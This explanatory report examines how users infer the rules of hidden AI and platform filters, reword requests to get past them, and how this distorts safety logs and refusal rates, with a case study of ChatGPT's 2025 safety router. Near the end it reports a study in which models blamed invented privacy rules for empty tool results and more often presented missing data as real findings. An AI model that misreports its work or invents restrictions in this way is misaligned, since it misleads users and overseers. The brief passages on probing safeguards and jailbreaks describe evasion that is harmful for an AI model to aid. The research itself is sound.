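# How users learn to work around hidden AI filters, and what this does to safety data

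## What a hidden filter does, what users see, and what overseers record

Online services that carry or generate text and images set rules about what people may post or request, and enforce most of them automatically. A filter is any mechanism that blocks, hides, redirects or waters down a request or a post, whether a company has trained it into an AI model or runs it beside one. A filter is opaque if its rules, thresholds or decisions are hidden from the people it affects. Nearly all filters are opaque to some degree. Companies publish usage policies that name forbidden categories, such as malware or fraud, but withhold much of what decides a particular case. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this gap across 14 generative AI tools.

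People who run into a hidden filter guess at its rules, share their guesses, and change their wording to get past it. The changed wording then enters the records that companies and regulators use to judge whether a service is safe.

### One request through a chatbot

Suppose someone bottling green beans at home asks a chatbot how to heat them so that no botulinum toxin remains in the jar. The question is about food safety, but it names one of the most poisonous substances known. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish outlines of what can happen next. The outlines agree on the main parts, though not every product has all of them.

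The request first goes to a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, here dangerous biology. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training. Several can run at once, each checking for a different harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on Fable, its most capable public series of models, also process stored memory, files, connected services and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. This may explain a report on the technology site Silicon Canals that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling triggered the biology classifier in new coding sessions by typing only "Hello".

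What the home canner sees at this point depends on the product. A developer who posted *Just trying to help report errors* on OpenAI's forum had received a generic message after a failed image request, "Your request was rejected by the safety system", with a request number and a link to a help site. He could find no form there for reporting errors. Software can receive more detail than this. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request to Claude, the response to the programmer's software contains a policy category such as "bio" or "cyber", a short explanation and a count of the text processed. The category is blank if the refusal fits none of the named areas. Programmers who build on Claude decide how much of this information to pass on to their own customers.

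Anthropic also keeps the classification scores of flagged consumer chats for up to seven years, but it keeps the text for only up to two, according to *How long do you store my data?* A score can therefore be kept for five years after the text is deleted, and during that time nobody can check the score against the text.

If the score stays under the threshold, the request reaches the model, which developers have also trained to decline certain requests. This second filter is part of the same network that writes the answers. The model may refuse explicitly, typically in a sentence or two of apology. It may also answer but leave something out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes training ChatGPT to discuss violence for educational purposes while omitting detailed operational instructions. If the reply doesn't mention the omission, it is a soft refusal.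 A canner who gets a vague paragraph about following official guidance cannot tell whether the model withheld something or just gave a mediocre answer.

The log may not separate classifier refusals from the model's own refusals either. In Anthropic's documentation, the refusal marker is for classifier decisions. A refusal that the model writes itself is returned as ordinary text, so somebody has to read the replies or run another classifier over them to count these refusals.

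Providers can also change a model's limits while people are using it. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that guides the model's replies. Anthropic does not mention notifying the user when it describes this practice. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Two people can therefore send the same sentence to the same model on the same day and get different treatment, so comparing results is an unreliable way to learn the rules.

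If the model does answer the canner, a further check can run on the reply while it is being written or afterward. A Claude reply can break off in the middle, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial reply. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a delay, after which the answer either continues or fails to appear. An earlier version of that page quotes the notice "This content can't be shown". Neither version treats an additional-check notice as proof that the user has broken a rule, so the canner still does not know whether she has.

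The system may instead hand the request to another model. Most requests blocked on Fable can go to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's own apps then show the user a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Redirection has not always been this open. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described how angry paying users in 2025 accused the company of secretly moving their sensitive conversations to inferior models. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that limit help with building rival AI systems. It explained, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and ship sooner with few mistakes. Anthropic then called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

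Even open redirection is recorded unevenly. Once a conversation on Anthropic's API has fallen back to a substitute model, later turns can go straight to that model for about an hour. No model declines those turns, so they carry no refusal marker, only an entry showing which model served them. One recorded refusal may therefore represent many turns with the weaker model.

Repeated flags can bring the whole account under closer filtering. OpenAI's earlier help page warned that many recent risky requests could lead to temporary extra checks on every request from that account, whatever its subject. Anthropic may make its detection more sensitive for repeat violators, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. Heavier measures include warnings, suspensions and bans. Trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged activity in context, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and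 credible risk to others. Users may not be told about lesser actions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify the person concerned, while Google commits to notifying users once it has confirmed a violation of its generative AI policy.

The canner will naturally rephrase a mistakenly blocked request and try again, as both companies recommend. Anthropic tells Fable users that editing the previous message often helps. OpenAI suggests a narrower scope with fewer unnecessary details, but adds that new wording does not change what its rules allow. OpenAI also lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the grounds for an account warning, though an honest second attempt can have the same wording in a log as an evasive one.

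Banned users can appeal, and the results give a little outside evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans in the second half of 2025, a ratio of roughly 3 per cent. This is a poor estimate of how often bans are wrong, because the company rules on its own decisions and some people with good grounds never appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists reasons for a ban that have nothing to do with harmful requests, such as opening an account in an unsupported country.

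### A post on social media

Posts on social platforms have an audience, so a platform can filter a post either by removing it or by showing it to fewer people. The author can discover that a post has been removed. If the platform instead keeps the post out of recommendations or search results, the author's own screen looks the same and only the number of views changes. Views also rise and fall for many other reasons, such as the hour, the subject and luck, so users often cannot tell whether a post has been demoted in this way, which they call a shadowban.

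The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give reasons for such restrictions and to file those reasons in a public database. The entries include the grounds and the type of action, but not the post itself. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, has a similar problem. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about account suspensions.

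A chatbot user can test a new wording alone, in seconds, by checking for a refusal. Someone posting to a platform has to wait for an audience, and the wording has to make sense to that audience as well as get past the filter. Evidence about one setting therefore needs separate confirmation before anyone applies it to the other.

### Errors, and the words for what users do about them

A filter can be wrong in two ways, and the provider's own policy is the yardstick for both.

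| | The filter lets it through | The filter blocks, hides, redirects or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy allows it** | Correct pass | False refusal |
| **The policy forbids it** | Missed harm | Correct refusal |

The canner's blocked question is a false refusal, and a full answer to a request for help with poisoning someone is a missed harm. The same table applies to posts, with wrongful removal or demotion in place of false refusal. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

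The standard for what counts as an error is less firm than it looks in the table. Anthropic calls the Fable safeguards "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the models for professional biology research. When a toxicologist's legitimate question goes to a weaker model, the classifier is working as designed, but this is also a false refusal if the usage policy allows her work. A company that measures errors against its classifier's design will therefore report fewer than one that measures them against its usage policy.

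Silicon Canals cited tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the question "What are mitochondria" went to the substitute model. Anthropic revised the biology safeguards in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Given what users had encountered, most of the eliminated fallbacks were probably mistakes. But the figure also counts correct fallbacks, so it does not show how much the rate of mistaken fallbacks or of missed harmful requests changed.

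False refusals tend to leave a flag and an annoyed user, but a missed harm may leave neither, in which case it looks like any harmless request that passed in the filter's log. So prevalence, the true share of all content or requests that breaks the policy, differs from the share that the filter catches. The refusal rate differs from both. It is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, for a stated set of requests and unit of counting.

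A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, built from experience and hearsay. For example, the canner might decide that the word "toxin" is banned and say so on a forum. A workaround is any change of wording, framing, account or service made to get past a filter. Algospeak is a workaround that changes the wording so that automated moderation is less likely to catch it but people still understand it, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". Adversarial phrasing hides or misstates what the user wants, or why, to avoid a refusal. It includes inventing a profession but not leaving out an irrelevant detail. Drift is a change over time in how people express the same thing, so that a classifier or label no longer fits.

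### Who relies on the records

Safety telemetry is the collection of logs, flags, labels and counts that a provider or regulator uses to judge what happens when people use a system. The provider's safety teams are the first to use it, to decide where to set thresholds, which accounts to investigate and what to train the next model to refuse. Anthropic monitors traffic to estimate how common particular harms are and to find patterns that can't be seen in any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Measured error rates also affect customers' bills. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, and it chose to charge in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives.

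Outside the companies, telemetry supports audits and regulation. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the designation subjects OpenAI to independent audits and lets vetted researchers request data to judge whether its measures are adequate. It is unsettled how far these duties apply to ordinary chat, as opposed to web search.

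Regulators already receive counts of moderation actions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts these actions by type of violation, method of detection and restriction applied. One piece of content can produce several actions. The company also files warnings under suspension of service, so an official who sees that category grow might mistake an increase in warnings for an increase in serious misuse.

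All these decisions depend on a reasonably steady relation between what the records contain and what people are doing. Three claims put that relation in doubt:

1. Wording that users change to get past filters corrupts safety telemetry, because classifiers miss it, reviewers mislabel it, and counts then follow changes in language as well as changes in behaviour.
2. Opaque filters push honest users towards adversarial phrasing, so that people with permitted requests come to write like attackers.
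3. Refusal rates mislead: a rise or fall in the share of requests refused can occur without any matching change in safety, in the number of mistakes, or in what people want from the service.

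## How users work out what a hidden filter forbids

All three claims begin with users changing their wording. What users change depends on what they think triggered the filter. Someone who believes a chatbot bans the word "toxin" will look for another word, while someone who blames bad luck will send the same question again.

Users tend to form beliefs about what a hidden filter forbids in similar steps. Something unexpected happens, and they guess at the cause, test the guess, compare notes with other people, and start again when the system changes. Researchers learned this mainly by interviewing social media users, and much of their work is about how software decides who sees a post rather than about how posts are removed. The evidence on AI tools is newer and comes largely from forum posts.

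### Social media: from a surprise to a theory

Facebook removed a transgender man's photographs of his chest surgery as nudity, although its rules make an exception for such pictures. He knew about the exception, but he also knew that no company could have people check every post. He concluded that the software could not distinguish his photographs from other topless ones, and he began to avoid posting them. Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed him and 23 other people from marginalised groups, mainly ethnic, sexual and gender minorities, for *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023). The researchers looked for people who had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

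Some participants inferred why a post was removed by looking at what the platform had left up. After Instagram took down a woman's picture of herself in a swimsuit, she noticed that advertisements with models wearing less stayed up. She decided that Instagram tolerates revealing pictures when a company pays for them. A TikTok user believed that TikTok removes videos from small accounts more readily and that large accounts belong disproportionately to white users, and concluded that moderation favours white creators.

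These people generally relied more on their own theories than on the published guidelines when deciding how to behave. One thought reading Instagram's guidelines was pointless because the company would only change them again. The man with the surgery photographs had a better reason to distrust the guidelines, because the published exception suggested that his pictures would stay up and they did not.

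People build their theories from what they see and what others tell them. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who would see their posts. The interviewers wrote a card for each factor a participant mentioned and asked the participant to arrange the cards. They then handed over new cards with factors from earlier research to see whether the participant would change the arrangement.

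Twenty-five of the 28 people drew on their own use of the platform, and half of the 28 combined this with outside sources such as friends and news articles. One person saw a button for hiding similar content and inferred that Facebook ranks posts by content. An exchange student in the United States ruled out location as a factor in Instagram's ranking because posts by American friends did not appear ahead of posts by friends in Singapore.

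Participants who relied only on observation all scored above the group's average for internet skills, and those who relied only on other people all scored below it. But judging by the study's percentages, only about three people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at best.

Users can mistake hearsay for confirmation. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments influenced the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same.

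Tests on social media are hard to interpret. A Facebook user who suspected that the platform was suppressing posts about transgender politics asked friends to like them. Few did, and the user blamed suppression, though the friends might not have bothered.

A participant in a later study went much further and recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook's reaction buttons had different effects. Three of the ten pressed only "like", three pressed only "love", three reacted as they normally would, and one did not react at all. They charted how often chosen friends, pages and groups appeared in their feeds, and concluded that "love" raised the frequency. With at most three people in each condition, chance could easily have produced this result. Hardly anyone else in the study tried anything so elaborate.

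The interviewers in the card study also judged how firmly people held their theories. They rated 17 of the 28 malleable and eight rigid, and could not classify the other three. A participant who claimed to understand 10 to 20 per cent of Facebook's feed tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the new cards. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from their own use of the platform, with little outside influence. Talking to others may therefore make some theories easier to change, although the boyfriend's remark made one more rigid.

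### When the system changes

The reaction-button experiment comes from *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021). DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users through seven weeks of online exercises and then interviewed them. She wanted to know what happens when a user's theory stops working, because platforms often change their ranking and moderation and seldom announce it.

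All 25 participants noticed changes, and 22 noticed a change in how an algorithm behaved, though they usually did not use the word "algorithm". They often confused algorithmic changes with other kinds. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the answers concerned visible features, such as the layout or a new option. A user may therefore revise a theory because a button moved, and miss a change in what the software filters.

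DeVito sorted the participants by how detailed their theories were. At the simplest level, people know only that some software makes decisions. At the next, they think it has a particular effect, such as choosing which posts friends see. People with more detailed theories list several factors that the software uses, and those with the most detailed theories put the factors in order, sometimes as a flowchart.

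People responded differently depending on the level of their theory. Those with simple theories watched and waited, ran small tests and adjusted habits they already had, such as their privacy settings. One said they might stop posting for a while until they understood better. Those with detailed theories targeted what they thought the mechanism was and, according to DeVito, usually managed to adapt. If the same is true of filters, a user who has noticed only that posts on some subject disappear will probably drop the subject or stop posting, while a user with a theory about keywords will change the keywords.

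Some users decide that adapting isn't worth the effort. Participants saw it as work that the company had imposed on them, and one would spend no more than an hour on each change. Whether they adapted depended largely on what DeVito calls the platform's spirit, the user's own idea of what the platform is and what it is for. Users form this idea from the company's stated mission, its conduct over time and what its features let them do. Participants nearly always tried to adapt to changes that fitted the spirit. When a change violated it, most of them left the platform, or used it less if they needed to stay.

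One participant had valued Tumblr as a place to explore sexuality and quit after it banned adult content. They resented Facebook's growing curation but stayed, posting less, because too many of their connections were there. A small group with detailed theories and a strong attachment to the platform resisted the curation instead. One of them believed that Facebook had started to favour a user's closest contacts, and tried to counteract this by going through neglected friends' old posts and liking them.

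DeVito had shown that discouraging theories about a platform gradually worsen people's view of it. Mayworm and colleagues found that this view also shapes the theories. The 24 people who had lost content often started with a poor view of the platform and based their theories on it, and the theories then made that view worse. A Black LinkedIn user had seen the company offer banners supporting Black Lives Matter, and then saw posts that mentioned the movement disappear, including her own. She concluded that LinkedIn would display support for the movement but would not host discussion of it.

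People in this group most often responded by replacing identity-related words with coded ones. Many also posted less or left. Instagram removed one woman's post about Black Lives Matter without naming the rule it broke. She suspected that enough hostile reports could trigger an automatic removal, and she had not posted since. The researchers sought out people who objected to a removal, so the interviews cannot show how often removals lead to this kind of distrust.

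### AI tools: banned words, bad luck and a hidden record

Because an AI tool answers at once, users can test each guess about a filter as soon as they make it. Official help is scarce. When Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 generative AI tools in late 2024, only five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action. Most of these appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or deleted images. Three of the 14 companies mentioned feedback from users who thought a content decision was wrong.

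All 14 tools forbid users to get around their restrictions. One of them, the image generator DreamStudio, also has a help page that explains why it blurs some pictures. The page tells unhappy users they "can always try again with a different prompt", which makes trial and error the official remedy for a mistaken block. It offers no appeal and does not ask for feedback.

To learn how people cope, the researchers searched Reddit in October 2024. They looked through seven forums devoted to six of the tools, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, for 16 keywords such as "censor" and "filter", and collected 5,185 posts. They sorted these by hand and kept 1,123 posts, with 33,465 comments, about moderation in general or about blocks during creative work such as fiction and art. They then drew 130 of those posts at random, with their 3,839 comments, and at least two people coded each one. New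 themes stopped appearing about halfway through.

The posts contained many examples of filters stopping pornography, scams and hate speech, and users of three of the six tools said they were glad of it. But false refusals and inconsistent decisions each came up for five of the tools. For all six, people objected that the filter ignored context, for instance by treating a battle in a story as a call for violence. These figures count tools and don't measure what share of users or requests ran into trouble.

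Many people posting about Midjourney and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, assumed that certain words block a prompt regardless of the rest of the prompt, though the companies published no list of banned words. One person who wanted a portrait reported that "headshot" was forbidden and blamed the word's violent meaning. Another complained that they had to learn the banned words by using them, and that each mistake added to a hidden count that could lead to a ban.

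Other users think refusals happen by chance. One user of Microsoft's Copilot reasoned that even harmless words can produce a picture that the filter rejects, since nobody fully controls what an image generator draws. Users who believe this have reason to resend the same prompt instead of changing it to avoid a banned word.

A ChatGPT user suspected that the system treats people according to their history, because friends who were always trying to break the model kept getting refusals, while 95 per cent of the user's attempts went through. OpenAI later made GPT-6 Astra stricter with flagged users, but this is not evidence that ChatGPT worked this way in 2024. Some posters also suspected favouritism. One could not use the names of Elon Musk or the podcaster Joe Rogan in a prompt, but could use those of other famous people, and thought the developers were acting on personal bias.

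Much of the evidence for these theories came from comparing similar requests. Copilot's filter blocked one user's request for a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but it allowed a wedding between Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book characters. Such comparisons take little effort, but one pair of results may reveal nothing about the rule because, as Gao and colleagues point out, moderation systems and image generators both behave partly at random.

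Unlike people using a social media feed, chatbot users can ask the system why it refused. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tried this and found the explanations nonsensical. When one user asked why some pencil sketches of foxes had disappeared, ChatGPT replied that it did not know. Another warned the forum that the chatbot has no access to the real reason and makes one up from the prompt. Sharing helped in this case because it gave readers a reason to discount explanations that look authoritative.

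Testing a filter can use up messages and put an account at risk. One ChatGPT user described redoing a message ten times to find the words responsible, which used up much of a limited message allowance. OpenAI banned another user over DALL-E prompts, and that person needed five months to recover the account. Some users skipped the search for forbidden words and turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

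### ChatGPT's safety router, autumn 2025

The Reddit sample records theories but not how any particular theory developed. That process is easier to trace in a dispute over ChatGPT in September 2025, where most of the steps happened within a few days.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The company was facing a lawsuit over a teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Testing of this routing began over the last weekend of September, according to Bellan's *OpenAI rolls out safety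 routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025).

ChatGPT did not tell users when it switched them to a different model. On 27 September a user posted on X that the service was sending messages to a model nobody had chosen. Technical data attached to the replies listed the model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that did not appear in OpenAI's documentation. Other people tried it and got similar results, The Decoder reported, and there seemed to be another hidden model for requests that might involve something illegal. Unlike most people who face a hidden filter, these users could be certain from the label that a switch had occurred, but they still had to guess what caused it.

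The next day, a user called Lex published a long answer, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025). It examines 48 exchanges between ChatGPT and one tester, who had given the chatbot a persona named Nexus. Lex picked out the messages that the hidden model had answered and sorted them by apparent intent, using another AI model to process the data. One of these messages was a contented remark to Nexus, and another asked how the persona's opinion differed from that of the underlying language model.

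Lex's main evidence was a pair of requests for a summary. The tester's chosen model handled "Distil that last reply for me", but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex inferred that the personal tone, not the task, had caused the switch. Lex concluded that the router policed emotional attachment to the chatbot and that OpenAI's talk of distress was a pretext, and called the evidence "irrefutable".

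The evidence was much weaker than that. The second request contains both praise and a name, so comparing the two requests doesn't reveal which mattered or whether both were needed. The two messages also came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have considered earlier messages. Lex did not report sending each version many times to rule out chance. Examining the messages that triggered a switch also doesn't reveal how many equally affectionate ones did not. Lex also read OpenAI's announcement too narrowly, since the company had offered acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation, not the only case.

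Still, the analysis is a good example of a folk theory at the detailed end of DeVito's scale, with a trigger, a mechanism and a motive. Lex drew the motive from a view of what ChatGPT was for, judging the router against a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to treat adult users like adults. Paying subscribers quoted by TechRadar made similar arguments. One wrote that the menu for choosing a model had become "basically UI theater", and there was no setting to turn the routing off. DeVito developed the idea of spirit for social platforms, but it seems to fit this dispute well.

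Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied for OpenAI on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He confirmed that the company was testing a safety router and described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system decided message by message whether to switch models, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

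This confirmed that the router existed but did not make clear what triggered it. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* said it was not entirely clear how sensitive a topic had to be. Lex's theory helped to fill the gap. The Decoder called Lex's analysis a technical review and reported its finding that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch. The article's opening sentence stated as fact that "emotional or personalized prompts" did so. A reader who then noticed a change in ChatGPT's tone could mistake the article for independent support for a theory based on one tester's conversations.

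Users who had learned the pattern could not rely on it for long. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically using reasoning models for complicated questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This does not show that OpenAI also stopped rerouting sensitive questions. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates to help ChatGPT spot risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues.

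It is unclear what happened to the September router. If ChatGPT's treatment of a message now depends more on earlier messages, users will learn even less from comparing two isolated messages than they did in 2025.

### People the studies miss

One former DALL-E user in the Reddit sample described thinking of something to try, worrying about another arbitrary warning, and not trying it. The user eventually stopped using the tool. Gao and colleagues could record this only because the user came back to write about it, and most people who give up on a product presumably also stop visiting its forum.

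Interviews can reach some users who have left a platform. Mayworm and colleagues found half of their participants through a recruiting service and interviewed a woman who had closed her Facebook account after repeated harassment and false reports. But neither their study nor DeVito's included AI users.

Many people who stay never post either. Someone who rewords a blocked question once and gets an answer has little reason to tell a forum about it, and someone who accepts that the refusal was right has even less. People with harmful aims have reason to keep a successful method to themselves. Others never find out that a filter has acted, which is especially likely with soft refusals and unannounced switches between models. Everyone in DeVito's 2021 study knew that algorithms were at work, but she notes that many other people may not.

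The samples are narrow in other ways. The people who sorted cards were students and other young adults around one American university, and 21 of Mayworm's 24 participants lived in the United States. Gao and colleagues chose only tools from US-based companies, and found just seven relevant posts about one tool, Perplexity.

These studies therefore show which theories exist and how people arrive at them, but are a poor guide to how common each one is. Forum posts in particular come from people who cared enough to keep trying or to complain, so they probably make rewording a blocked request look more common than it is, and giving up look rarer.

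## How accurate users' theories are, and why false ones last

In August 2025, crowds in several American cities were protesting against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many users believed that social media companies were hiding the news, so thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles, a code name for the protests meant to get their videos past the algorithm. Some raved about Sabrina Carpenter's set and others described the light show. One man filmed himself in front of chanting marchers and explained that TikTok might remove the video if he used the real word.

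BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that the linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book about algospeak, saw no evidence that the companies had suppressed posts about the protests. He thought viewers engaged with videos that used the code word "music festival" because they enjoyed being in on the secret. The coded videos did better than ordinary protest videos, and people took the difference as proof of censorship. The youth-marketing firm YPulse reports that one post about the "Los Angeles Music Festival 2025", captioned "you weren't supposed to see this", had more than 319,000 likes.

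The belief lasted because acting on it seemed to confirm it. People who suspected a filter changed their wording, the new wording brought in extra viewers, and they took the extra viewers as evidence of the filter. This can happen just as easily if the filter doesn't exist. The advice to use code words can even be right for the wrong reason, because TikTok recommends videos that it predicts people will interact with, and a code word that people like to click on may increase a video's reach.

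Aleksic's explanation is plausible, but the BBC article gives no view counts for the two kinds of video. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a political creator who had used the code, told the BBC she had "no clue" whether it made a difference.

A similar loop can form when creators drop a subject because they fear suppression. Viewers then see less of it and may conclude that the platform is burying it. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, said TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day without identifying the offending passage. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man" and noticed that fewer large accounts were discussing Epstein by name.

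The same can happen when users leave. In January 2026, many people moved to a small platform called UpScrolled after allegations that larger platforms were suppressing protest content. David notes in *Blurred Lines* that the allegations had little independent verification, but that the perception seems to have been enough to make people move. The platforms they left presumably had less protest content afterwards.

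### Why trial and error misleads

Chatbot users who test a filter that behaves partly at random can easily draw false conclusions about it. Suppose a filter blocks a certain harmless request half the time, whatever its wording, and has just blocked 1,000 people. Each of them changes a word and tries again. About 500 get through, conclude that the change worked, and tell others. The rest have nothing to report. A forum could then fill with about 500 sincere but wrong accounts of how to get past the filter, since resending the original request would have worked just as often.

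This gets worse if the people who failed keep changing words. After four attempts, only about 60 of the 1,000 will still be stuck, and everyone else can credit their last change. Checking a success helps less than one might expect, because about 125 people would see their first new wording pass three times in a row.

These users' inference is understandable. If a word were banned, the request would always fail with the word and pass without it. A filter that blocks requests at random half the time would produce the same sequence, a block and then a pass, only a quarter of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore put the probability of a ban at 80 per cent. But a prompt contains many words, and there was probably little reason to suspect that particular one beforehand. Resending the original prompt is a much better test, because a single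 pass would refute a strict ban.

Weaker rules are far harder to detect. If a new word raised the chance of passing from 50 to 60 per cent, a user would, by a standard statistical calculation, need nearly 400 attempts each with and without the word to detect the difference reliably. Hardly any users have the patience or the message allowance for that many attempts.

Social media users face a different problem, because a post may fail simply for being dull. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey on how people decide that a platform has shadowbanned them. The most common methods were noticing a drop in engagement (44 per cent) and checking from a second account (42 per cent). A second account can at least show that a post is missing from search.

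An experiment on Instagram shows how easily a user could form a false theory. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), journalists used 20 test accounts to post spam and insults, and checked whether the accounts' ordinary photographs still appeared on the page for a hashtag the journalists had invented. Before the offensive comments, all but one of the photographs were visible. Two days afterwards, only 24 of 37 were. A user with just one of these accounts could easily have concluded that Instagram was punishing it. But visibility had also fallen, to 54 of 77 photographs, for accounts that posted no such comments. By the end, 55 of the 57 photographs from the offending accounts had appeared at least once. The Markup never found out what caused the drop.

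Users can also make the opposite mistake and overlook moderation. Felaco (2025), in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, asked 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26 about an imaginary creator, Andrea, whose LGBTQ+ videos get few views. Participants were told that the videos were of high quality and followed the rules, but many still blamed poor videos or thought the subject too serious for an app that people open for fun. Only a small minority suspected the algorithm. The participants mostly watched videos rather than posting them, so they had little experience of losing an audience, and creators may be much quicker to suspect the platform.

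Users may not form any theory about a silent filter. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports the result in its title from two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. It builds on a study of Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people who were notified that Facebook had removed their comment became less likely to post similar ones, while filtering comments from view had no significant effect. The most likely reason is that users never noticed the filtering. If so, the people who believe a platform is filtering them and the people it does filter may be largely different groups.

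### When the system gives a false reason

Chatbots can also mislead users by inventing explanations. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether AI models would blame a safety rule for an ordinary technical fault. Singh gave four models 30 routine requests and 12 simulated tools for looking up business data, such as medical records, contracts and stock levels. Each tool appeared to work but returned nothing useful. It might send back an empty list, a blank field, an unfamiliar error code or a record with almost everything missing. Nothing in the models' instructions or the tool descriptions restricted access, so an honest reply would have been that the system had returned no data.

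Another AI model sorted the replies. Of the 396 usable ones, 43.2 per cent reported the failure honestly and 56.6 per cent presented it as a real finding, for example that a customer had no profile. Only one reply counted as a false safety refusal, and it cited the limits of the model's functions rather than a policy.

Singh then repeated the test with an extra instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. False safety refusals rose from 0.25 per cent to 3.95 per cent.

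| Model | False safety refusals, neutral instructions | With safety wording added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 117 | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 96 (1.0%) | 3 of 75 (4.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 63 | 2 of 65 (3.1%) |

Nine of the 15 false refusals under the safety wording involved medical records, and none involved stock or financial data. When asked for a patient's allergies, one model replied that it could not access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols". A nurse who got this reply might rephrase the request or explain her job. If the database had started working again by then, she would get the record and conclude that her new wording had satisfied the privacy rule. The log might record the first reply as a refusal.

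The models had already tried to look up the medical record and received nothing, so privacy was not why the answer was missing, even though the instruction to protect confidential information gave them some reason to withhold it. The more serious limits are that the counts are too small to rank the models and that the models are much older than those in use in late 2026. Singh also tested only single exchanges and ran the Llama models once. The results show that ordinary safety wording can lead a model to invent a rule, but not how often commercial chatbots do so. In this test, the models far more often reported an empty result as fact.

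### When the denial is false

A company's denial can correct a false theory only if users believe it, and they often have good reason not to. In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that "Shadowbanning is not a thing", but The Atlantic's *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* cites evidence that it is. TikTok, Meta and YouTube told the BBC in 2025 that they suppress only content that breaks their published rules, and that they always notify the user. Yet when The Markup posted ten spam comments on Instagram in 2024, eight were visible only to the accounts that posted them, and Instagram sent no notice.

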